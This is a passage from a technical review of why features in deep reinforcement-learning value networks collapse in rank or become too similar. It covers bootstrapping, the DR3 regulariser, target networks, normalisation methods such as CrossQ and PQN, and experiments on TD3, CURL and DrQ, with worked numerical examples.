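The TD loss has no term that rewards similar features, and the Bellman equation usually requires the features of successive state-action pairs to differ. The similarity must therefore come from the training process. One proposed cause is that the network repeatedly fits its own earlier estimates. Another is that noise in the gradient steps favours co-adapted features. A third is that the targets carry too little information, or change too often, to keep the features distinct.

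### When the rank falls

In their 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues tracked srank during training on five Atari games, several simulated robots from Gym and a 16-by-16 grid world. In offline training, it fell in all three settings after an initial learning period, and on Atari it often ended at 20 to 100 directions out of 512. It still fell when they used four times as much data. It also fell with CQL, which lowers the estimates for actions unlike those in the data, so such actions cannot be the whole cause.

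In online training on Atari, srank fell earlier when the agent made more gradient updates per environment step. Extra updates also give a collapse more time to develop, so Kumar and colleagues compared runs after equal numbers of updates. In four of the five games, the runs with more updates per step still had lower srank.

Results on the simulated robots were less consistent. When SAC trained online with more updates per step, srank rose on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d and fell only on Ant, a more complex task. Bootstrapping does not always lower the rank, so a good explanation should also cover the cases where it doesn't.

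### Refitting earlier estimates

To explain the fall, Kumar and colleagues divide training into rounds. In each round, the network fits targets computed from the previous round's estimates, while the policy and the data stay fixed. They then replace the network with kernel regression, a method that predicts a value by combining the training targets, giving more weight to those from similar inputs. One round becomes

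Q_{k+1} = A(R + γPQ_k), with A = G(cI + G)⁻¹

Q_k is the vector of estimates after k rounds, R is the vector of rewards, and P gives the probability that one state-action pair follows another. G holds the similarities between training pairs. The constant c accounts for gradient descent stopping before it has fitted the targets exactly.

Along a direction where G has eigenvalue g, the matrix A multiplies the targets by g/(c + g), which is below 1 if c is positive. With c = 1, a strong pattern with g = 9 keeps 90 per cent of its size, and a weak one with g = 1 keeps half. If the network were trained only on its own predictions, five rounds would leave 59 per cent of the strong pattern but only 3 per cent of the weak one.

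Real training adds the rewards again in every round, so the weak patterns do not disappear. Starting from estimates of zero, the rounds add up to

Q_k = A M_k R, with M_k = I + S + S² + … + S^(k−1) and S = γPA

Suppose S multiplies one direction by 0.9 and another by 0.5. The singular values of M_k then develop as follows.

| Rounds | First direction | Second direction | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
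| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

The second direction keeps growing but accounts for a shrinking share of the total. With many directions, the weakest eventually fall below the 1 per cent cutoff, and srank drops. The theorem generalises this calculation. If S is positive semi-definite, meaning symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, the srank of M_k never rises from one round to the next.

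The paper also extends the theorem to any normal matrix S, one whose singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For these matrices it states only that srank falls along some infinite subsequence of rounds, and even this weaker claim can be false. If the eigenvalues of S are 0.5 and −0.9, the singular values of M_k are 1.5 and 0.1 after two rounds, and 1.88 and 0.18 after four. The smaller value has grown relative to the larger, so with a cutoff of 7 per cent srank rises from 1 to 2.

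Normality is a strong assumption. The shortest-way policy in the 20-cell grid violates it when A is close to the identity, because most moves never follow another move. Kumar and colleagues offer a version of the result that covers nearly all matrices, but it measures rank by eigenvalues instead of singular values. The two measures changed in almost the same way on the features of trained networks.

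A more basic difficulty is that the proof also works with c = 0, when A is the identity and each round is an exact pass of tabular policy evaluation. The srank of M_k can still fall, even with no filter and no network. The true map from rewards to values is uneven, since a reward pattern that persists over many steps adds up to much larger values than one that cancels out. The theorem does not separate this harmless unevenness from damage done by training. It also describes M_k, the matrix that turns rewards into values, not the feature matrix Φ.

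A second model in the same paper does describe features, using a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no activation functions. Gradient descent makes the large singular values of the features grow faster than the small ones, so srank falls within a round. The next round's targets come from the resulting estimates, so the loss of rank can compound.

Rewards and transitions can restore some of the lost directions. But Kumar and colleagues show that once the targets are close enough to the previous estimates, rewards and transitions add no directions, and the rank falls as long as some fitting error remains. Their result assumes that each round ends at the minimum of the TD error plus a penalty on srank. Because this assumption builds in a preference for low rank, the result shows how such a preference could accumulate from round to round but not how strong it is in a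 real network.

### Removing the bootstrap

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Kumar and colleagues changed one part of training at a time and measured srank again.

| Targets and setting | What happened to srank |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, with new random weights each round (grid) | Fell |
| Bootstrapped, for a fixed policy (Atari) | Fell |
| Observed returns from the data (Atari) | Rose, then levelled off |
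| Exact values of the current policy (grid) | No significant fall, and a rise with longer training |

An observed return is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed in the recorded episode, so it contains no estimate. Since srank fell even with new weights in each round, damage carried over in the weights cannot be the only cause. Srank also fell when the policy was fixed, so a changing policy is not necessary for the decline.

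The features kept their rank with the exact values in the grid as well as with observed returns. Observed returns are noisier than bootstrapped targets, and fitting that noise might take up extra directions in the features, but the exact values contain no such noise. Bootstrapping is therefore the most likely cause of the lost rank among the factors in the table.

The bootstrapped runs evaluated next actions chosen by a policy, which may not appear in the data, whereas observed returns require no next action. Replacing bootstrapped targets with observed returns therefore removes the unseen actions as well as the bootstrapping.

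### Noise that favours co-adapted features

The DR3 paper starts from the fact that a large network can fit the same data with many settings of its weights. Gradient descent uses random batches, so its steps are noisy, and the noise keeps moving the weights among these solutions. Kumar and colleagues ask which of these solutions the weights can stay at.

Suppose every TD error is zero and noise moves the weights by a small amount ν. To first order, the estimate changes by ∇Q(s,a)·ν and the target by γ∇Q(s',a')·ν, where the gradients are with respect to the weights. If the two gradients are alike, the estimate and the target move together, so the TD error stays small. Otherwise, the noise creates errors, and correcting them gradually moves the weights elsewhere.

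The analysis turns this into an implicit regulariser, a quantity that noisy training tends to reduce although it is not part of the loss. In its simplest form it is a sum over the training transitions:

R(θ) = Σ [‖∇Q(s,a)‖² − γ∇Q(s,a)·∇Q(s',a')]

The first term also arises in ordinary supervised learning with noisy labels, where it favours solutions that are insensitive to small changes in the weights. The second term is specific to TD learning. Because of its minus sign, R gets smaller as the gradients on the two sides of the Bellman update become more alike. For the last layer, the gradient of φ(s,a)·w with respect to w is simply φ(s,a), so that layer's share of the regulariser is

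Σ [‖φ(s,a)‖² − γφ(s,a)·φ(s',a')]

This is the link to feature co-adaptation: a larger inner product between successive features lowers R.

Whether the first term can offset the second depends on the data. Let φ(s,a) have length 1, let φ(s',a') point the same way with length 3, and let γ be 0.99. If the next pair never appears as a current pair in the data, R is 1 − 0.99 × 3 = −1.97, and making the second vector longer lowers it further. If the next pair is also in the data and leads back to the first, R also includes the squared length of φ(s',a') and is 1 + 9 − 2 × 0.99 × 3 = 4.06. Here, shorter vectors give a lower R.

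More generally, if every next pair also appears exactly once as a current pair, R is at least (1 − γ)Σ‖∇Q(s,a)‖². Minimising R then favours small gradients over large inner products.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The network has far more weights than there are training transitions, and it fits the Bellman equation exactly on all of them.
- The noise is Gaussian, and it acts in the same directions of weight space as the TD updates do.
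- The simple formula above also requires the accumulated noise to be equally strong in every direction. The real noise depends on the data and the architecture, and its form is unknown.
- The current weights compute both the estimate and the target, so there is no separate target network.

The second term also treats the next pair's gradient as a constant, so it directly changes only the current pair's features. The next pair's features change because both pairs share an encoder. The example with vectors of length 3 shows which features have a low R, but it does not show that training will produce them.

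An experiment with trained agents fits the prediction. Kumar and colleagues took a network that played well and had small inner products, then continued training it offline with DQN or CQL. The inner products rose and the policy got worse at once. The training loss stayed generally low, so the drift does not come from a failure to fit the targets.

### Actions missing from the data

The regulariser implies that bootstrapping should be much less dangerous when the next action comes from the data. The DR3 paper tests this on two Atari games by training networks in four ways on 1 per cent of the transitions that an online DQN agent collected.

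| Method | Training target | Inner product of successive features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised regression | Observed return | Low and stable |
| Offline SARSA | Reward plus the estimate for the recorded next action | Low and stable |
| TD learning | Reward plus the average estimate over actions drawn from the policy that produced the data | Kept rising |
| Q-learning | Reward plus the estimate for the highest-valued next action | Kept rising |

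The comparison between offline SARSA and TD learning is the most informative. Both bootstrap, and both estimate the value of the policy that produced the data, so their targets should agree on average. But TD learning also draws actions that are ordinary for this policy yet absent from the data, and their absence seems to be enough to cause co-adaptation.

A related result in the DR3 paper suggests why their absence matters. With fixed features, TD learning of the last-layer weights does not converge if

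Σ φ(s,a)·φ(s',a') ≥ (1/γ) Σ ‖φ(s,a)‖²

If every next pair also appears once as a current pair, the left side is at most Σ‖φ(s,a)‖², so the inequality cannot hold unless all the features are zero. It can hold when the next pairs are missing from the data and have longer feature vectors than the recorded pairs.

The SARSA comparison supports the theory only if the 1 per cent sample kept successive transitions together. The explanation requires the recorded next pairs to be in the training data as current pairs too. If the sample consisted of single transitions drawn at random, most of those next pairs would not appear as current pairs, and SARSA would have nearly the same problem as TD learning.

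The result is also hard to explain with the self-fitting account. Offline SARSA fits its own earlier estimates in every round, and the kernel model applies equally to recorded and unrecorded next actions, so offline SARSA's rank should fall like that of any other bootstrapped method. One possible explanation is that the two papers measure different things, since small inner products between successive features do not guarantee a high srank.

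Gulcehre and colleagues trained an agent online for 50 million frames, then froze it and used it to generate data for a copy that continued training. The copy's srank stayed flat under Q-learning. It rose when the copy trained on observed returns or used behaviour value estimation, a bootstrapped method that, like SARSA, uses recorded next actions. Bootstrapping from recorded actions therefore did not lower the rank in this experiment, although the copy trained on a stream of data from a fixed policy rather than a small fixed dataset.

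In another experiment, two agents with the same architecture trained on the same batches in the same order, but only one chose the actions in the game. The passive agent ended with a lower rank. Both agents reused the data equally often, so reuse alone cannot explain the difference. Actions missing from the data might explain it. When the active agent overestimates an action, it tries the action and discovers the error, whereas the passive agent may keep using the wrong estimate in its targets.

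Results on the 16-by-16 grid suggest that unseen actions are not the only cause of rank collapse. The grid has at most 1,280 state-action pairs, and the online runs kept a buffer of 10,000 transitions, so the buffer is likely to have missed relatively few pairs, yet the rank still collapsed. Self-fitting remains a plausible cause there, even if the theorem explains it poorly. Unseen actions also do not yet explain why more updates raised the rank on three of the simulated robots.

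### Rewards that rarely come

In some games an agent can play for a long time without earning any reward. Its training targets are then almost all zero, and the easiest way for the network to output zero everywhere is to make its features zero.

A single output layer does not require the features to be zero, since w·φ is zero whenever φ is perpendicular to w. But when many output heads with different weights share one encoder, each head pushes the features towards zero along its own weight vector, and enough heads together push them towards zero in every direction.

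This is the mechanism behind the idealised case described earlier, in which srank goes to 1 as the features vanish. Lyle and colleagues keep the random weights of the heads fixed while the features train. With infinitely many heads and no reward, the feature matrix follows

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

where P now contains the transition probabilities between states. A component that is the same in every state decays at rate 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A component that averages out to zero after one step decays at rate 1. At t = 10, about 90 per cent of the constant component remains but less than 0.01 per cent of the other. The features therefore become nearly identical across states long before they vanish.

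Bootstrapping causes this difference in decay rates. If the heads were trained on observed returns of zero instead, the γP term would disappear from the equation and all components would decay at rate 1. The features would still vanish, but without first becoming alike.

The Atari measurements agree with the general idea. Lyle and colleagues found a higher feature rank in Pong, where points are frequent, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where they are rare. Feature rank collapsed most in QR-DQN, an agent that predicts many quantiles of the return with separate outputs, much like the many heads in the analysis. A DQN variant had a higher feature rank in Montezuma's Revenge when it also had to predict random signals. Each combination of agent and game had only three runs.

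Yet the idealised model predicts collapse even when rewards are frequent. Under one way of scaling the learning rate and the output weights, the features go to zero whatever the rewards are. Under the other, every feature becomes a multiple of the policy's true value, so the representation has rank one. Bellemare and colleagues reject this representation because it cannot express the values of other policies. The model makes it plausible that zero targets shrink features, but it does not explain why features do not collapse in Pong. A likely reason for this mismatch is that the model fixes the output weights, while a real network trains them together with the encoder.

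Small features carry a further risk in ReLU networks. When a unit's output is already close to zero, a noisy gradient step can push its input below zero for every state. The unit is then dead and receives no gradient that could revive it. Lyle and colleagues suggest that this happened to QR-DQN in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Targets that keep changing

Even informative targets may make a network worse at fitting new ones if they change often. Lyle and colleagues tested this without reinforcement learning, using 1,000 images of handwritten digits. A network learned to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network, then those of another, and so on for 30 rounds, keeping its weights between rounds. Given the same training budget for each target, smaller networks did worse on later targets than on earlier ones, while networks with about a million weights did better.

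Changing targets can thus slow a network's learning, but that is not the same as collapse. In the grid experiment with exact values, the targets changed along with the policy, but srank did not fall significantly.

Unlike a supervised network, which begins with random weights, a value network begins each new round with the weights that best fitted the previous round's targets. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two possible disadvantages of this starting point.

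The first concerns the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the gradients ∇Q of every two training pairs. Standard proofs that a large network can fit its data require this matrix to have full rank. Random initial weights ensure that with probability 1, but weights left over from an earlier round might not. The rank could therefore fall, though this argument doesn't prove that it does. The last layer contributes ΦΦᵀ to the kernel, so collapsed features lower the rank of that part, but earlier layers can make up for it. Kumar and colleagues also saw srank fall in the grid when they used new random weights in each round, so feature collapse does not require old weights.

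The second disadvantage is a weak gradient at the start of a round. If the previous round ended at a minimum, the gradient on the old data and old targets is zero. Only two things can then produce a gradient: new data and changes in the targets. After k episodes the newest one makes up 1/k of the replay buffer, so Wu and colleagues obtain

starting gradient = (1/k) × gradient on the newest data + effect of the changed targets

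After 1,000 episodes, the newest episode supplies about a thousandth of the data. The paper concludes that the whole gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/k, but this follows only for the last step of an episode, where the target is just the reward and does not change. At earlier steps, the second term remains and may be large. The formula also assumes that the buffer keeps all data. Once a buffer of limited size is full, the share of new data stops shrinking.

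Wu and colleagues tested the idea by changing how often training draws old transitions. On a task in which a simulated humanoid runs, favouring older data led to smaller gradients and lower scores than uniform sampling, while favouring recent data led to higher scores. Their main experiments measure gradients and performance, not the rank of the features, so the weak gradient may better explain why a network is slow to repair collapsed features than how they collapsed.

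### Dead units and the learning rate

Low rank can also develop without bootstrapping. Gulcehre and colleagues compared offline DQN with behavioural cloning, which uses no value estimates. With the usual settings, the rank collapsed only in DQN. At high learning rates it also collapsed in cloning, and the network had many dead ReLU units. The same happened in DQN at lower learning rates.

The activation function mattered just as much in Gulcehre and colleagues' experiments on DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation tasks. An agent with a recurrent network kept its rank throughout training with tanh, but its rank fell to very small values with ReLU. Both versions of the agent trained on bootstrapped targets.

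Neither the self-fitting models nor the DR3 regulariser accounts for dead units. Kernel regression and linear networks have no units that can die, and the DR3 analysis treats the network as a smooth function of its weights. Dead units may make a moderate loss of rank permanent. Bootstrapping would supply unstable or uninformative targets, and ReLU would prevent the affected units from recovering. This would fit the late collapses in long DQN runs, where many units were dead, but not the sharp drop in rank during the first few updates, when few were.

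## What the target network does to feature similarity

The two main explanations of collapse treat the target network in opposite ways. The DR3 analysis leaves it out, while the self-fitting model takes it to an extreme, keeping the targets fixed until the network has finished fitting them. Most agents fall between the two.

*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without a target network, each update moves both the estimate and its target, which can make training diverge. How closely the two move together depends on the features.

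### One update, with and without the delay

Take a single transition with features φ for the current pair and φ' for the next, and train only the last-layer weights w. The TD error is δ = r + γφ'·w̄ − φ·w, where w̄ stands for the weights used in the target. A gradient step of size α adds αδφ to w. If the target is frozen, w̄ stays where it is. If it is live, w̄ equals w and the target moves as well:

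frozen target: change in δ = −αδ‖φ‖²

live target: change in δ = −αδ(‖φ‖² − γφ·φ')

If the features are identical with length 1 and γ = 0.99, the bracketed term in the second line is 0.01, so the live version corrects the error 100 times more slowly.

That comparison makes the frozen target look better than it is, because its error is measured against old weights. If the network fits the frozen target completely and then copies its weights to the target network, the TD error returns at γφ·φ'/‖φ‖² times its previous size, which is 99 per cent for identical features. The table shows how the error changes in four cases, with ‖φ‖ = 1 and α = 0.1.

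| Next pair's features | Live target: error after each update | Frozen target: error after each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to φ | × 0.9 | × 0 |
| φ' = φ | × 0.999 | × 0.99 |
| φ' = 2φ | × 1.098 | × 1.98 |
| φ' = −2φ | × 0.702 | × −1.98 |

For identical features, the live version halves the error in about 693 updates. The frozen version needs 69 copies, or about 138,000 updates if the agent copies its weights every 2,000 updates. Delaying the copies makes each fitting problem easy, but the values reach their correct level much later.

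In the third row the values diverge under either target. If there is no reward, the true value is 0, but an estimate that starts at 1 is above 900 after ten copies. A live target gets there in about 73 updates, whereas ten copies take 20,000. A soft target with η = 0.005 grows smoothly and doubles the estimate every 150 updates or so, compared with every seven for a live one. (All this assumes that the next pair never appears in the data as a current pair, since training on it would correct its value.)

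Real agents can diverge even with a target network. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses SAC agents, which normally have a soft target. With wide, unnormalised critics and four updates per environment step, 31 of 64 runs on the Walker2d robot reached the paper's divergence limit within 80,000 steps. The values took tens of thousands of steps to reach that limit, which is at least compatible with the target network's delay slowing divergence without preventing it.

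In the last row, the estimate is stable with a live target, but the delay in updating a frozen one makes it swing between ever larger positive and negative values. Copying the network before it has covered about two thirds of the distance to each target avoids this.

So far the frozen target has not helped, but it can when there are two transitions. Suppose the reward is zero and each feature vector has two components.

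| Transition | φ | γφ' |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| Second | 0, 3 | −4.5, 4.5 |

If the network trains on both transitions at once with a live target, the weights spiral outwards at any step size, because the second transition's feature vector is three times as long as the first's and its corrections to w are much stronger. A complete fit to a frozen target removes that imbalance. The first fit makes the two weights equal, so all the targets become 0, and the second fit gives the correct values.

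There is no general account yet of when the delay helps. Lu and Mo (2025), in *Approximation to Deep Q-Network by Stochastic Delay Differential Equations*, model the target network as a delay term and find that it contributes to stability. But *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) notes that the usual theory does not fully explain the effect even for Q-learning with linear features.

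### Likeness and drift

The target network also complicates the measurement of similarity. When the next pair's features come from the copy, the inner product has two parts:

φ(s,a;θ)·φ(s',a';θ') = φ(s,a;θ)·φ(s',a';θ) + φ(s,a;θ)·[φ(s',a';θ') − φ(s',a';θ)]

With a target network, feature similarity depends on how similar the features of successive state-action pairs are within one network. It also depends on drift, which is how far the next pair's features have moved since the target network was last copied.

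Drift between the value network and the older target network can hide a collapse or imitate one. If the value network gives every pair the features (1, 0) and the target network gives every pair (0, 1), the measured similarity is 0 even though both networks have collapsed. If the value network gives the current pair (1, 0) and the next pair (0, 1), but the target network still gives the next pair (1, 0), the measured similarity is 1 even though the value network's features for the two pairs differ.

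With a soft target at η = 0.005, the weights from k updates ago contribute a share of 0.005 × 0.995^k to the target network, so it lags by an average of 199 updates. With a hard copy every 2,000 updates, the lag grows from 0 to 2,000 and then resets. The amount of drift depends on both the lag and how fast the encoder is changing.

The DR3 paper takes inner products between features from a single network, so drift between the value network and its target copy does not affect them. He et al. compare features from the value network with features from the target network, so the similarity they measure depends on both the drift and how alike successive state-action pairs are. A fall in their measure can therefore mean that successive pairs have become more distinct, or only that the encoder has started to change faster. Measuring just after a hard copy, when drift is zero, would distinguish the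 two.

### Collapse with a target network in place

A target network does not prevent collapse. Kumar and colleagues first measured falling srank in 2020, in DQN and SAC agents that both used target networks. The DR3 paper, also by Kumar and colleagues, reports extremely large inner products between successive features in an offline Q-learning agent that used a target network too.

The self-fitting account would predict this. The delay stops the network from training on its own latest estimates within a round, but the next copy puts those estimates into the targets.

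It is still possible that the delay makes collapse milder. To find out, one has to compare agents with and without it.

### What replaces the delay

Deleting the target network without other changes often fails. In *CrossNorm*, Bhatt, Argus and colleagues (2019) removed it from DDPG, the single-critic predecessor of TD3, and the agent learned none of four simulated-robot tasks. When they also normalised the critic's features, using averages over current and next state-action pairs together, the agent learned faster than the original DDPG. On a fixed set of a million transitions, subtracting the average feature was enough to stop the values from diverging.

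The matrix Shared from the five small examples shows why that might work. Its rows have a squared length of 111, and successive rows have an inner product of 110. With γ = 0.99, the bracket in the live update is therefore 111 − 108.9 = 2.1, about 2 per cent of the 111 that a frozen target would give. Subtracting the average row changes the squared length to 0.75 and the inner product to −0.25. The bracket is then 0.9975, compared with 0.75 for a frozen target, so the live target corrects the error faster.

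*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to SAC. It puts current and next state-action pairs through the critic in one joint batch, so that batch normalisation (BatchNorm) uses the same averages for both. A separate target network would normalise next pairs with averages gathered from current pairs, whose actions come from older policies. CrossQ also uses wider critics. With one update per environment step, it matched or beat two methods that make 20 updates per step on nearly all of six simulated-robot tasks. Without a target network, critics with ReLU units and no normalisation diverged, but replacing ReLU with bounded activation functions was enough to keep them stable.

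To explain CrossQ's performance, Bhatt and colleagues measured the bias of its value estimates. The bias was higher than in one of the competing methods on some tasks, and lower or about the same on others. Because bias does not measure feature similarity, these results don't show whether CrossQ's features collapse.

PQN, from Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, does without both the target network and the large replay buffer. It collects fresh transitions from many copies of the environment at once and uses layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the activations separately for each input. The accompanying theory extends the two-pair calculation to all the weights and the whole data distribution. For stability, the following must be negative for every direction v in weight space:

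γE[(v·∇Q(s',a'))(v·∇Q(s,a))] − E[(v·∇Q(s,a))²]

With one transition, only the last layer, and v of length 1 pointing along φ, this reduces to γφ·φ' − ‖φ‖², the bracket from before with its sign reversed. (A second condition covers the curvature of the network, and its effect shrinks as the layer gets wider.)

LayerNorm limits the length of the features, so the first term stays bounded however unusual the next actions are. The proof uses a small penalty on the weights to control what remains. Gallici and colleagues found that LayerNorm worked without the penalty except in a counterexample designed to make TD learning diverge.

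Limiting the length deals with cases like φ' = 2φ but not φ' = φ, because two vectors of length 1 that point the same way still leave a bracket of 0.01. LayerNorm can therefore make a live target safe, but similar features will still slow learning.

PQN reached the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex DQN variant, across 57 Atari games in a small fraction of the training time. This result does not isolate the effect of removing the target network, because PQN's targets also mix in several steps of observed reward, and on ten games these targets scored significantly higher than one-step bootstrapping. PQN also trains on fresh data, which may leave fewer next actions unseen, and by the DR3 account this should reduce co-adaptation. The paper's main comparisons cover scores and training time but not feature ranks, so they cannot confirm this.

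### The later target-free agents

Later results with CrossQ have been more mixed. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) reports that the plain version can be sensitive to tuning on DeepMind Control, another set of simulated robots. Normalising the weights as well made it more stable, and in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) this allowed higher update-to-data ratios. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) tried CrossQ's two changes on Q3C, which has a critic but no actor. On Walker2d, the only task tested, learning was faster at first but final performance was about the same.

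The most useful comparison for feature collapse is in *Bridging the Performance-Gap Between Target-Free and Target-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the same agents trained with and without a target network by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns early and finishes well.

| Agent and games | Loss from removing the target network |
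|---|---|
| DQN, 15 Atari games, no normalisation | 60% |
| DQN, 15 Atari games, LayerNorm | 10% |
| DQN with a larger encoder, 10 Atari games, LayerNorm | 8% |
| Offline CQL with the larger encoder, 10 Atari games, LayerNorm | 26% |

Normalisation thus replaces much, but not all, of the benefit of the delay. According to the paper, CrossQ's successor also does better when the target network is put back.

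Vincent and colleagues then tried a compromise that freezes only the last layer. The target becomes r + γφ(s',a';θ)·w̄, with features from the current encoder and old last-layer weights. In the two-pair calculation this counts as a frozen target, because an update to w leaves w̄ alone. Updates to the encoder still move the target immediately. Without normalisation, this cut the loss from 60 per cent to 18, so most of the damage in that experiment came from feedback through the last layer. (The drift term also disappears, since one encoder supplies both sets of features.)

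In DQN with LayerNorm, srank over the first 20 million frames was lower without a target network than with one, and freezing only the last layer when computing targets recovered most of the difference. These agents differ only in how they compute their targets, so this is good evidence that delayed targets help keep srank high. Removing the target network also lowered srank in offline CQL. With SAC on seven hard DeepMind Control tasks, srank was again low in the target-free agent, but that agent used BatchNorm and the agent with a target network did not. Dormant units cannot be the main reason for the low srank in SAC, as they never exceeded 7 per cent in any of the SAC agents.

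The full method trains a chain of output heads on the shared encoder, each learning from the one before it. With nine trained heads, DQN with LayerNorm performed 6 per cent better than with an ordinary target network, and its srank was well above that of the single-head version. The higher srank is hard to interpret because REM also kept a high srank with many heads while its successive features co-adapted. Vincent and colleagues do not report inner products or cosines between successive features, so it is unknown whether removing the delay makes those features more alike.

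### When a network predicts its own features

Target copies serve a different purpose in self-predictive learning, where an agent trains its encoder to predict the next state's features from the current state's. An encoder that outputs the same features for every state predicts perfectly but is useless. TD learning has a similar structure, but *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) points out that it also has rewards. A value network with constant features can satisfy the Bellman equation only if every step earns the same reward.

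The usual protection is to stop the gradient through the target. Training may then change the prediction to match the next features, but it may not change the next features to match the prediction. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this can be enough. Let Φ hold the features of all states, let P contain the transition probabilities, and let B be a linear predictor. The prediction error is

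E = ΦB − PΦ

The proof takes two steps. If B is always the best possible predictor, the error is perpendicular to the features, as in any least-squares fit, so ΦᵀE = 0. With the gradient stopped, the encoder moves only in response to that error:

dΦ/dt = −EBᵀ, and therefore Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −(ΦᵀE)Bᵀ = 0

ΦᵀΦ therefore never changes, so the singular values of Φ stay constant and features that start with full rank keep it. In the paper's experiments, the features began to collapse when either the gradient was not stopped or the predictor was not well fitted.

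In *Bridging State and History Representations*, stopping the gradient through the target kept the columns of the feature matrix far closer to perpendicular than training through both sides did. This held whether the target used the current weights or a slow average of past weights, so the protection did not require a delay. Value networks already stop the gradient through the target, even in CrossQ, which has no target network. Adding a target network to a value network therefore contributes only the delay, not this protection.

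In practice, a value network lacks the well-fitted predictor because its last-layer weights w and its encoder train together in small steps. If w were always the best fit to the current targets, the TD errors would be perpendicular to the features. The same two steps would then keep ΦᵀΦ constant, at least for an encoder that can adjust each pair's features freely.

A constant ΦᵀΦ also doesn't guarantee that different states keep different features. Four states with features (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have the same ΦᵀΦ as four states with features (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). In the second set, the first two states are indistinguishable, and so are the last two.

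Deep encoders trained in finite steps do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and their rank can fall even with a target copy. *iQRL* (Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues) reports this on two difficult tasks, a simulated dog running and a humanoid walking, and calls it dimensional collapse, another name for rank collapse. Training the features to predict rewards as well did not stop it. Predicting rewards rules out the constant solution, but an encoder can do so from a few directions and lose the others. Quantisation, which rounds each feature to one of a fixed set of levels, did keep the rank up.

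## What the experiments on TD3, CURL and DrQ show

He and colleagues measured successive features in TD3, which receives the state as a list of numbers, and CURL, which receives only images, to find out whether the features become too similar in practice. They then added a penalty on feature similarity to both agents and to a third, DrQ, and compared the scores.

### The agents

TD3 works from a vector of sensor readings such as positions and speeds. An actor that looks for high value estimates tends to find the ones that are too high, and Fujimoto and colleagues designed TD3 to limit the damage. Its two critics train towards one shared target:

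target = r + γ × min[Q₁(s', π(s') + ε), Q₂(s', π(s') + ε)]

The critics Q₁ and Q₂ and the actor π in this formula are all target copies. Taking the lower of the two estimates counters the overestimation. The small random noise ε builds in the assumption that similar actions have similar values. TD3 also updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, so that the critic's error can shrink before the next actor update. Fujimoto and colleagues had found that, without a target network, value estimates on the simulated robot Hopper stabilized when the policy was fixed but diverged when the policy was trained on them.

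How much the second critic matters depends on the robot. When TD3 no longer used the lower of its two critics' estimates, its average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant but rose slightly on HalfCheetah, from 9,533 to 9,793.

CURL adds an extra training task to an existing agent. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, used SAC for simulated robots and a version of Rainbow for Atari. On the robots, the extra task works as follows:

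1. Take a batch of 512 observations, each a stack of three frames, and cut two random crops of 84 by 84 pixels from each 100-by-100 image.
2. Pass the first crop through an image encoder to get a vector q of 50 numbers.
3. Pass the second crop through a momentum encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first encoder's, to get a vector k.
4. Train the image encoder to match each q with the k that came from the same observation.

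The loss for one q is

−log [exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σ exp(qᵀWkᵢ)]

Here k₊ is the matching vector, the sum runs over every k in the batch, and W is a learned matrix. This loss is contrastive, meaning it is low when q fits k₊ much better than it fits the other vectors. The critic's TD loss also trains the image encoder.

CURL's contrastive loss affects the features φ(s,a) only indirectly. It shapes the 50 numbers that describe the image, whereas φ(s,a) is the output of a later layer with 1,024 units and also depends on the action. The loss also rarely compares an observation with its successor. After 100,000 environment steps with each action repeated four times, the replay buffer holds about 25,000 transitions, so an observation's successor is in the same batch only about 2 per cent of the time.

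DrQ has no contrastive loss. It makes two randomly changed versions of each image and averages their value estimates (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022, *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*).

### Measuring the agents against the bound

He and colleagues derive an upper bound on the similarity of successive features from the Bellman equation and call it the distinguishable representation property. For features scaled to length 1, it is

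φ(s,a;θ)·E[φ(s',a';θ')] ≤ 1/γ − r²/(2‖w‖²)

The distinguishable representation discrepancy (DRD) is the left side of the bound minus the right, so a positive DRD means that the features break the bound. Features of length 1 have an inner product of at most 1, and 1/γ is about 1.01 when γ is 0.99, so only steps with a large enough reward can break the bound.

He et al. averaged the DRD over mini-batches in five training runs per agent and task. They tested TD3 on four simulated robots in PyBullet and CURL on four tasks from DeepMind Control. They conclude that TD3 stays within the bound while CURL does not, and that exceeding it may hurt CURL's performance.

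The published plots make this less clear. In He and colleagues' panels for TD3 on Hopper and Walker2D, the vertical axes appear to run from 0 up to 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, and values above 0 break the bound. For CURL, the axis extends to 0.6 on Finger Spin and 0.2 on Walker Walk, but appears to stop at 0 on Cheetah Run. Axis ranges are only a rough guide to the curves, but whether an agent stays within the bound may depend on the task as much as on the agent. Individual pairs can also break the bound even when the average is below 0.

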